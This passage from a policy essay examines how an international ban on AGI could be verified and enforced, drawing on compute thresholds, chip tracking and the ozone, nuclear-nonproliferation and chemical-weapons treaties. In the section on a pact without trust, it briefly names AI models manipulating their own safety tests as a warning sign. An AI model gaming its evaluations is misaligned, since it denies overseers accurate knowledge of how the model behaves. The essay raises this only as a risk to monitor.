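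Deterrence doesn't require anyone to sign a treaty, so a country can't escape it by staying out of one. But it is a poor substitute for a ban. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a government would have to guess when a rival's AI project had become intolerable. If it acted too early, it might start a war over an ordinary product, and if it waited too long, the rival might already have built what it was trying to deter. Two rivals advancing at the same speed might also never alarm each other enough to attack, and could both reach superintelligence at about the same time.

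Threats of sabotage would work better if they backed a treaty. If the treaty set a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, every government would know in advance what might provoke an attack. A suspected country could also let inspectors in and clear its name, which it can't easily do when its rivals rely only on spies.

### Two rivals as the world's police

The United States and China could enforce a ban on others only if they acted together, or at least did not obstruct each other. At present they are competing to win over the same countries. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a draft American letter to dozens of countries, warning that any country joining China's AI framework would be excluded from a US-led coalition. Under a ban, each power would be tempted to overlook violations by its friends and to see the other's enforcement against them as an attack.

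In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) replies that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The MIRI draft is also designed to work without trust, since both governments would receive everything the inspectors found and make their own checks.

This approach is better for discovering violations than for responding to them. A government that thought AGI was dangerous would want to stop an ally's secret project as much as an enemy's, but one that thought AGI was fairly safe might prefer to help its ally and share the results.

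Nuclear weapons limit what the two could do by force. As precedents for military action, Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The only measures they cite against North Korea, which did acquire them, are sanctions, which failed.

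Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understood the danger to accept the risks of limited military action. That is hard to believe if the target is Russia, and harder still if one founder would be attacking the other. But a coalition might rarely have to consider military action. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, the two with by far the most AI chips would be the founders. The other seven get most or all of their advanced AI chips from abroad, so the coalition could hold them back if it cut off the supply before they had bought enough.

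Smaller states, for their part, would complain that the treaty is a cartel. The Council could amend it without their consent, since other members may only recommend changes. Any member could attack a suspected project and justify the attack afterwards. But only the Council would judge the attack, and a founder could veto a finding against itself. To Indonesia or Brazil, this might look like a scheme by the two countries with the best AI to keep it and stop everyone else from catching up.

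The complaint is fair about power, but less so about what each state gives up. The founders would give up far more than Indonesia or Brazil, neither of which is near to building AGI, and all four would be safer if AGI is dangerous. Smaller members would also keep access to today's AI. Scher and colleagues would let the Council admit states with special leverage over AI, which might include the Netherlands and South Korea. That would make the treaty fairer and help secure the supply chain, but each new Council member would add another veto.

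### Would it take a world government?

Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a lasting halt would need something like a world government. The best reason to think so is that methods keep improving, so a given ability requires less compute each year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate than the sixfold one, in which the compute required falls threefold a year. At that rate, two and a half years from now a single chip could do what takes 16 chips today. At sixfold a year, this would take about a year and a half.

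To keep the ban equally strict, inspectors would soon have to watch people who owned one powerful chip, and later people with ordinary home computers. They would have to do this in every country for as long as the ban lasted. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

The main reason given for restricting research is that better methods let fewer chips do the same work. If methods improved by only 25 per cent a year, it would take more than 12 years for one chip to do the work of 16. The coalition could then concentrate on data centres and leave each government to police its own territory. International inspectors already do something comparable at more than 700 nuclear facilities without governing the countries that own them.

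Barnett's objection is therefore much stronger against a ban that covers only chips than against one that also covers research. It still has some force against the broader ban, because even slow progress adds up over several decades. A treaty that governments could lift once they knew how to build superintelligence safely might end before its inspections became intolerable, but a permanent ban could not.

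### A rich country that refuses

Suppose a wealthy country of ten million people has bought 100,000 H100s for about $3 billion. It has an ambitious national AI company but no chip industry or nuclear weapons. The United States and China sign the MIRI treaty and most of the world follows, but this country declines.

Running at half speed, its chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of a recent frontier training run, in a little over three weeks. If AGI took 100 times as much computation, a run would last more than six years with today's methods. If methods improved by 25 per cent a year, waiting for better ones before starting would hardly help, because the wait and the run together would still take about six years. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, the total would be less than two years. The coalition's milder measures all take time, so they depend heavily on whether the rest of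 the world has stopped its research.

The coalition would first try to persuade the country to join. As a member, it could keep its chips if it allowed inspections, replace them as they wore out, and perhaps get a promise of military protection. The United States has already tried using access to chips to win cooperation. A rule issued at the end of the Biden administration capped the number of chips most countries could buy, but allowed a higher cap for those that accepted security and reporting terms, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in 2025. The coalition's offer would fail if the country's leaders thought AGI was safe enough to build.

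The coalition would then stop selling it chips. That would prevent the project from growing but leave it with the 100,000 chips it already had. If a fifth of the remaining chips wore out each year, about 33,000 would be left after five years, still enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under three months. Limiting sales before the country bought so many chips would have worked much better.

The country might also rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. Inspectors would watch rented chips in member states, but middlemen could hide the real customer. In November 2026 the United States restricted exports to foreign data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). A coalition might use a similar rule to stop the country from renting chips. However, *U.S.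 to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that the American rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. A holdout on good terms with the US government might therefore face fewer of them.

Skilled staff might be harder to replace than chips. The agreement would bar members from assisting forbidden research, and members could also make it a crime for their citizens to work on the project. If only a few hundred people in the world can lead a frontier training run, a country of ten million probably has very few of its own. Restricting access to staff would fail if the company had already hired its team, or if AI models could do most of the work.

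Sanctions would follow, and in the earlier example they would deter a party that saw only a 2 per cent risk if they caused losses greater than four-fifths of the value of success. Losses that large would be hard to impose on a rich country. If it exported oil or gas, its customers would suffer too, and some of them would look for ways to keep buying. Sanctions would also have to do this damage before the project succeeded, which is plausible over six years but much less so over two.

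If all this failed, members could sabotage the data centre or bomb it. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, and this country couldn't threaten nuclear retaliation, but it might have a powerful protector. The draft lets any member attack without asking the Council. But if the country hosted an American naval base, China would hesitate to bomb it, and the United States might keep asking for more time.

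An attack could also come too late. Bombs would destroy the chips, but if the company had finished training its model and sent copies of the weights elsewhere, the coalition would have to find every copy and any chips that could run it.

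## Could a secret project be found in time?

Inspectors could probably find a secret project with 100,000 AI chips before it produced AGI, but they might never find one with 1,000. So a ban's chance of stopping cheaters depends heavily on how many chips it takes to build AGI, and that number falls as methods improve.

### Detection, response and breakout

A ban holds against a cheater if

D + ℓ < T,

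where D is the time the other parties take to detect the project, ℓ is the time they take to respond, and T is the breakout time. Suppose a project needs 18 months to reach AGI. If intelligence agencies find it after ten months, the others have eight months to confirm the finding, agree on what to do and stop the work. If the agencies need 20 months, it no longer matters how quickly anyone responds.

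Whether the parties can detect a secret project and respond in time matters more than how many governments sign. If they never can, a single cheater can break a ban signed by 190 governments. Additional cheaters would mean more projects to stop, but they wouldn't cause more failures as long as the parties could always detect and respond to them in time.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar test to a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Inspectors must find a secret project in the second country before it overtakes the leader's frozen models. In Gan's model, a project begun at the start of the pause would overtake them in 12 months, one begun a year later in 8.6 months, and one begun after two years in 5.7 months. The time shrinks because Gan assumes compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a later project starts with more of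 it. Inspectors who always took ten months would catch a project begun at the start of the pause in time, but not one begun a year later. A ban that kept new chips under inspection would slow this decline, though better AI methods would still shorten the time.

Inspectors can deter cheating without being nearly certain to catch it. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if the other side catches it in time and the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

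But a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued winning more highly, would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, which is over three times the most that either country in the example would pay for. Gan's response to cheating is also too weak for a ban. The other side starts racing again, which protects its own position but ends the ban. To save the ban, the other countries would have to stop the cheater's project.

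### How small a project must inspectors catch?

At half their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, N H100s finish a training run of F FLOP in

F / (0.5 × 10¹⁵ × N) seconds.

The MIRI draft treaty would leave 16 chips unmonitored. They would take about four years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, while 1,000 chips would take 23 days. Scher and colleagues calculate two years for the 16 chips because they assume less precise arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast.

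The table shows how many chips a project would need to finish a run before the other parties could detect it and respond.

| Size of run | Chips needed if detection and response take a year | If they take three months |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft treaty's limit) | 63 | 250 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (about a recent frontier run) | 6,300 | 25,000 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP (100 times as much) | 630,000 | 2.5 million |

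If inspectors work four times as fast, they can ignore projects four times as large. These figures understate the time inspectors would have if the project still had to buy chips, hire staff and run experiments, and overstate it if the project started from an existing model. Nobody knows which row is right for AGI. Scher and colleagues set their limit low to leave a margin, so a project that broke it with 100 chips might still be far from AGI.

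Algorithmic progress reduces the number of chips a secret project would need. Suppose AGI would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, and detection and response take a year. A secret project would now need 630,000 chips to finish within that year. If methods improved sixfold a year, the number would fall below 10,000 in about 2.3 years. If they improved by 25 per cent a year, the same fall would take nearly 19 years.

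### Finding the chips

Satellites can reliably find data centres only above roughly 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellite images reveal most data centres drawing over 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The main sign is cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. In one test, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The test was small, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better than a researcher using open sources. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if a government was deliberately hiding a site, nobody could completely rule out even one with 100,000 chips.

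Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more of them. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100 AI chips. Electricity records can narrow the search, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night.

Sales records cover smaller purchases too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP in under eight months. One secret project is very unlikely to have all the missing chips, but inspectors couldn't rely on what owners chose to declare.

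Searching for old chips matters most when a ban begins. After that, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, which is feasible because so few companies make them. They could halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres, but would use both methods.

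In future, chips might report their own locations, for example by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places. Scher and colleagues think devices that could withstand tampering by a competent government are two to five years away. Manufacturers would then have to build them into new chips or fit them to old ones.

| Method | Readiness | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Available now | Much less reliable below about 10,000 H100s |
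| Electricity records | Available where power companies cooperate | Many other users have similar demand |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Feasible with the chipmakers' help | Doesn't cover chips already sold |
| Inspections | Available now | Inspectors must enter sensitive sites |
| Devices on the chips | Two to five years of development | Must resist tampering by governments |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Available now | Someone has to be willing to talk |

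### Checking what registered chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check that nobody is using them for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to do this. The data centre logs its work, inspectors rerun some of the jobs to check the log, and the owner then shows that too few hours are left over for a forbidden run.

A stricter limit gives more protection against better methods, but it makes this accounting much harder. A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 560,000 of them, or 0.6 per cent. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the site's work. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have to account for only a little over a third.

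Another option is to restrict how much data can pass between groups of chips. Chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would need access to the building but wouldn't have to read anyone's code. This limit could probably be imposed with small changes to existing equipment. Most of the other technical methods Scher and Thiergart examine need years of research, but they stress that inspectors with enough physical access can often manage without them.

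If doubts remained, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. That would be very reliable, but nobody could use the chips for permitted work in the meantime.

### Why research is harder to check than chips

Research into better training methods would be harder to detect than chips, which are physical objects with serial numbers, because it can begin with one person and a small computer. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had found about half of them using fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total, which eight H100s can do in three days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The MIRI treaty would not monitor them either, since it exempts clusters up to twice that size.

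Inspectors have a better chance at the next stage, when researchers need far more chips to test whether a method works on a large scale. If a secret team ran this test at a registered data centre, inspectors reviewing the training code there could notice the unfamiliar method.

It's also hard to say what counts as forbidden research. Anyone can count FLOP, but inspectors would have to judge whether a paper on making medical AI more efficient would also help someone build AGI. Scher leaves open where to draw that line and lists 28 possible measures for policing it:

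- Eight help to find or prevent secret projects, such as search warrants, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers.
- Twelve apply to declared organisations, such as resident auditors and automated reviews of their code.
- Five check what registered chips are doing.
- Three aim to keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would help most to find secret projects, and both are available now. The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

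Large projects are much more likely to leak than small ones. If each person on a secret project independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 87 per cent with 200 staff and 18 per cent with 20. The chance per person could be much lower in a police state, and the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme lasted for years with far more than 200 staff. AI could make leaks rarer by replacing most of the researchers. Scher notes that once AI can do the research alone, a secret project needs only compute, and copies of an AI model are harder to find than people. That is a strong reason to agree on a ban before such models exist or spread.

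A research ban could work without catching everyone. Most people and companies would obey the law, and investors would stay away. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its level before the ban, but calls this speculative. If methods improved at a tenth of their present rate, the number of chips needed in the earlier example would take 23 years instead of 2.3 to fall from 630,000 to 10,000.

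Monitoring researchers would have considerable drawbacks. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could matter, and some of the 28 measures would have inspectors monitor their work computers or review their papers before publication. He warns that governments could abuse these powers to persecute opponents or suppress legitimate research.

### When openness is dangerous

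Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to build weapons, but they seldom make such agreements. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. Each side has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers its own security. For example, if inspectors need to know where a country keeps its missiles to count them, an enemy could use the same information to target them.

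This problem is acute at data centres. The same building may hold secret military work, customers' private data and the weights of a company's best model. An inspector who leaked a training method would help a rival and any cheater trying to build AGI. Even a list of data centres is sensitive. Chips gathered in known places are easier to disable if their owner breaks the treaty, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage, but a government that fears an attack would see this as a reason to refuse.

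Of the two main parties, the United States would probably worry more about losing secrets, because its models are better. China would probably worry more about an attack on its chips. It has far fewer of them, so an attacker who knew where they were could more easily destroy a large share.

Some methods would reveal fewer sensitive details. Automated tools could review a company's code and report only whether it broke the rules, and inspectors could repeat a company's training jobs inside a data centre that both sides trusted. But Scher and Thiergart call such a site "a tall order", and other ways of hiding sensitive details may not yet be secure against a determined government. Most of the methods that governments could use immediately, such as sending inspectors into buildings, are intrusive.

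*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma in which states want to restrain a rival's military technology without giving up its civilian uses. Switching off every large cluster would be easy to check and would reveal few secrets beyond the clusters' locations. The MIRI treaty would keep today's AI running, so its inspectors would have to see much more.

An agreement is still possible. In a later book, Vaynman finds that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. States that expect to be deceived sometimes take the risk of an agreement with intensive inspections. The United States and China seem more likely to reach an agreement this way, so a ban might depend on having inspection methods ready when the opportunity comes.

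### Could a pact work without trust?

Wagman, a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering, argues that Washington and Beijing need only agree that certain catastrophes would be bad for both, even if they distrust each other and disagree about privacy, censorship and military AI. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, or models getting better at manipulating their own safety tests. When the signs appeared, both would slow or pause specified work. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

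Wagman's model is the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), she explains that it combines shared rules, expert reviews and increasingly serious consequences for countries that don't comply. More than 120 countries have adopted the task force's rules on cryptocurrency. She prefers this precedent to nuclear arms control because governments built nuclear weapons at identifiable sites and tested them in ways that others could verify, while private companies develop AI on commercial equipment all over the world.

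Gan's example supports her argument about deterrence, since a 32 per cent chance of detection was enough to make cheating unattractive. But one undetected project might be enough to defeat a ban on AGI, whereas the financial system can keep working despite a lot of undetected money laundering. Growing costs also take time to deter a cheater, and one close to AGI might not have to bear them for long.

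Wagman's pact also doesn't remove the obstacle that Coe and Vaynman describe. A pact without trust has to rely more on monitoring, which makes rivals feel exposed. Checking for her warning signs would require unusually close access, because outsiders can't otherwise tell how much of a company's research is done by AI or how its models behave in tests. Counting chips and checking that they aren't training large models would reveal less, so a ban with simple limits might be easier to verify than Wagman's milder pact, even though it would require both countries to give up much more.

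Brookings is more cautious than Wagman. It recommends regular exchanges between American and Chinese technical experts, and postponing red lines until the exchanges have restored "a minimum level of trust". For a ban, the two positions are closer than they look, because neither government would have to believe the other's promises, but both would have to believe that the inspections worked. Their experts could test the inspections together at a few data centres before either country had to stop anything.

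## Which international bans have held, and whose cooperation did they need?

The bans on ozone-destroying chemicals, on chemical weapons and on the spread of nuclear weapons have mostly held for decades, and each needed only a few governments to start. This supports the idea that the United States and China could start a ban on AGI and bring in the rest. But every one of these bans has had violators who succeeded for years. The bans survived because no single violation could ruin them, which might not be true of a ban on AGI.

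The table compares four cases by how many parties joined, how many were essential, what a defector gained, how others found out about the defection, and what happened to the defector.

| | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Spread of nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Cloning people and editing embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 198 | About 190 | 193 | No world treaty |
| Essential parties | Four big users at first, then China and India | The two superpowers, and every country able to build a bomb | The United States and Russia | Every country with suitable clinics |
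| Defector's gain | Slightly cheaper foam | Protection from attack | A weapon against people without gas masks | Fame, perhaps a business |
| How others found out | Air measurements | Inspectors, spies and exiles | Victims, then investigators | A journalist and the defector himself |
| What happened | Closures, fines, a jail term | Sanctions, bombing or acceptance | Air strikes, loss of voting rights | Prison |

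### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required them to halve CFC production and use by 1998. They later tightened this to a complete stop by the end of 1995 for rich countries and 2010 for poor ones.

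The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. But it came into force once 11 parties with two-thirds of the world's consumption of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, had ratified it, so no small country could delay it. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) lists 20 large users of these chemicals. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia accounted for about 85 per cent of what those 20 used in 1986.

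There were also few producers, and the largest, the American company DuPont, came to want a ban. DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains that the company was making little money from CFCs by the 1980s. Its chemists had identified substitutes that would sell for five to ten times as much, but nobody would buy them while CFCs were available. An international limit would create a market for them. DuPont came out in favour of a limit in 1986, a year after British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

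In 1987 American goods and services worth $28 billion a year involved CFCs, and industries insisted that no acceptable alternatives existed. Many American industries then managed without CFCs sooner and at lower cost than anyone had predicted, which is a reason to be sceptical when companies say a ban would ruin them. The precedent is less reassuring for AGI, because DuPont could sell its customers another coolant, but an AI company has no obvious substitute for a machine that does all intellectual work.

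The Montreal Protocol restricted members' trade with countries that stayed out. Members stopped importing CFCs from these countries in 1990 and stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also agreed to stop buying refrigerators and air conditioners containing CFCs from them, and to consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as electronics.

The threat of a ban on goods made with CFCs helped bring South Korea into the Montreal Protocol, although members could never have carried it out in full. South Korea was making more of its own CFCs every year and could probably have become self-sufficient, but it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and its main markets were members. It joined in 1992. A year later the treaty's experts concluded that the ban would be impractical, because the chemicals often left no detectable trace.

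China and India, with nearly 40 per cent of the world's people, wanted money before they would join the Montreal Protocol. Rich members set up a fund to cover the extra costs of poorer ones, with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and another $80 million for when China and India joined. Each new member then put more pressure on the remaining countries to join, because it left them with fewer countries to trade with.

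### How scientists caught the CFC-11 cheats

One of the banned chemicals, CFC-11, is used to expand insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, so emissions should have come only from old foam and equipment, and should have dwindled. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the amount in the air fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, but only about half as fast after that. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent.

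A change in air circulation could have produced part of this effect, and in their models the true increase might be as little as half that size. But two other measurements pointed to new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, and most industry is in the north. CFC-11 levels at an observatory in Hawaii had also begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Demolished buildings couldn't plausibly release so much so suddenly. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

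Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China. By simulating how the weather had carried the pollution, they located the source mainly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The researchers' Dialogue Earth article, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, puts the rise in emissions from eastern China at around 7,000 tonnes a year, which is about half of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest, because too few stations cover the other regions.

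Undercover investigators had already reached some of the culprits. *Blowing It* (2018), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, presents evidence from 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces. One company representative said the legal alternative cost about 1,000 yuan ($150) more per tonne, according to the trade news site Cooling Post.

The Chinese government then cracked down, and it describes its measures in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Officials inspected 1,172 companies in three months of 2018 and fined six. They destroyed three hidden CFC-11 plants, one behind a seafood workshop. They also stationed inspectors at all 16 factories that produced CFC-11's main raw material as a by-product. Chemical companies offered whistleblowers up to 500,000 yuan.

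Park, Western and colleagues (2021) report in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that the region's CFC-11 emissions had fallen from about 15,000 tonnes a year to 5,000 by 2019. Emissions of related gases that escape during production fell first, which suggests that illegal production had dropped in 2017 and 2018. Global CFC-11 emissions returned to roughly their 2008–2012 level. NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the monitoring networks, estimates in its *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) that the whole episode will add less than 2.5 per cent to the ozone-destroying chlorine in the air.

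The punishments were mild. EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases* describes a company that used 850 tonnes of CFC-11 over three years. If it saved 1,000 yuan a tonne, it saved 850,000 yuan in total. The authorities took 2.1 million yuan in fines and confiscated profits, and an employee went to jail for ten months. Leaving the jail term aside, cheating would still have paid for any company that put its chance of getting caught below about 40 per cent.

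The three plants were also much too small to account for the 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes that experts think violators made each year. Most violators apparently shut down without anyone finding them, perhaps because the inspections scared them off or they couldn't get raw materials.

The CFC-11 case is encouraging about small groups of cheaters whose own government turns against them, but we can learn much less from it about a project that a government runs itself. Emissions began to rise around 2013, scientists announced the rise in 2018, and it was over by 2019. Detection and response thus took about six years, four times as long as the 18 months that the secret AGI project in the earlier example would need. The ozone layer could withstand that delay because the cheaters were producing only about 4 to 6 per cent as much as the 20 large users had consumed in 1986.

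The ozone treaty had no inspectors to search for secret plants, and it depended on scientists who were already measuring the air. That arrangement is fragile for a permanent ban because the measurements may not continue. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

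### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Part of the reason is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. It lets the first five keep their weapons for the time being, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and forbids other members to acquire any. About 190 countries have joined.

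The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries had ratified it. China and France stayed out until 1992, so the treaty didn't need every country with nuclear weapons. The superpowers were essential because they could protect their allies and put pressure on them. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs but relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan worked on nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and the United States, which defended them, made them stop.

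Inspections and controls on materials have also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large plant. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency account for such material in civilian plants. After India used a reactor supplied by Canada to make the plutonium for its 1974 test, the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to coordinate their export controls.

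Much of the most important cheating still came to light late or by luck. Inspectors visited Iraq throughout the 1980s but learned the scale of its secret weapons programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The inspectors did better in North Korea, where in 1992 they noticed that the plutonium didn't match what the government had declared. The world therefore had 14 years' notice of the first North Korean test but failed to prevent it.

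Since 1968 four more countries have built nuclear weapons, about one every 15 years: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Israel probably built its first a little earlier. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The consequences for these countries have been inconsistent. North Korea has endured heavy sanctions, but nobody has attacked it. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests and lifted most of them within a few years. In 2008, nuclear exporters exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that refuse full inspections. Iraq and Iran, which had not built a bomb, were attacked. A government might conclude that the dangerous course is to start a weapons program and not finish it. That lesson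 would be more harmful with AGI, because a defector that was nearly finished would have a strong reason to hurry.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is now under strain. Its members meet every five years or so to review it, and the conference of April and May 2026 ended without an agreed document. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) says this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which had been under international inspection. The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

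Like Iran, the five recognised nuclear powers were an obstacle. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames them for resisting serious talks on disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball describe them working together, despite their quarrels, to remove specific commitments from the draft. Countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five don't keep their side of the bargain. A ban on AGI would avoid this grievance if it bound the countries that founded it as strictly as the rest.

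A failed review conference doesn't change any country's obligations under the NPT, which remains in force. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, still counts it among the most widely accepted security treaties. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, sees strong verbal support for it but weak follow-through. A better test of the treaty than a conference's outcome will be whether Iran, or an American ally that has lost confidence in American protection, decides to build a bomb before the next review conference in 2031.

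### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is stricter than the NPT because it allows nobody to keep the weapons. It has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, over 90 per cent of it Russian or American. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stocks, in Kentucky, in July 2023. Russia and the United States had both missed their deadlines by years, and the other members gave them more time.

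The ban on chemical weapons needed the United States and Russia because they owned nearly all of them. Both could agree without giving up much, since soldiers with masks and suits can survive a gas attack, the wind can blow the gas back, and both countries had nuclear weapons to deter their enemies. Chemical weapons are most useful against unprotected people, and Syria used them that way.

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a deal between Washington and Moscow. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but hadn't declared everything. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. Investigators also held Syria responsible for several chlorine attacks.

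These attacks were easy to discover, since there were victims, videos and soil samples, but much harder to respond to. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the UN investigation that had blamed Syria. The United States launched missiles at Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights. Bashar al-Assad nevertheless stayed in power until rebels overthrew his government in December 2024. The new government promised to help inspectors find and destroy the remaining chemical weapons.

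Syria, which had a powerful protector, broke the Chemical Weapons Convention for years after joining it. The ban survived because other countries didn't rebuild their own stockpiles in response. Sarin was terrible for Syrians, but it gave the Syrian government no advantage over the United States or France.

The convention's inspection rules are stronger on paper than those in the MIRI draft. Any member can demand a search of any site in another member's territory at short notice, and only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop it, whereas a single founder can block a search under the MIRI draft. But no member demanded such a search in the convention's first 25 years, even of Syria. Governments may have feared provoking searches of their own sites, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. A right to inspect doesn't deter much if no government dares to use it, so inspectors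 of an AGI ban would probably need to make routine visits that no government has to request.

### Cloning and gene-edited babies

No worldwide treaty forbids cloning a person, but nobody is known to have done it in the three decades since scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. Governments tried to write a treaty, and nearly all of them opposed cloning to produce a baby, but some insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research, and others refused. In 2005 the UN General Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

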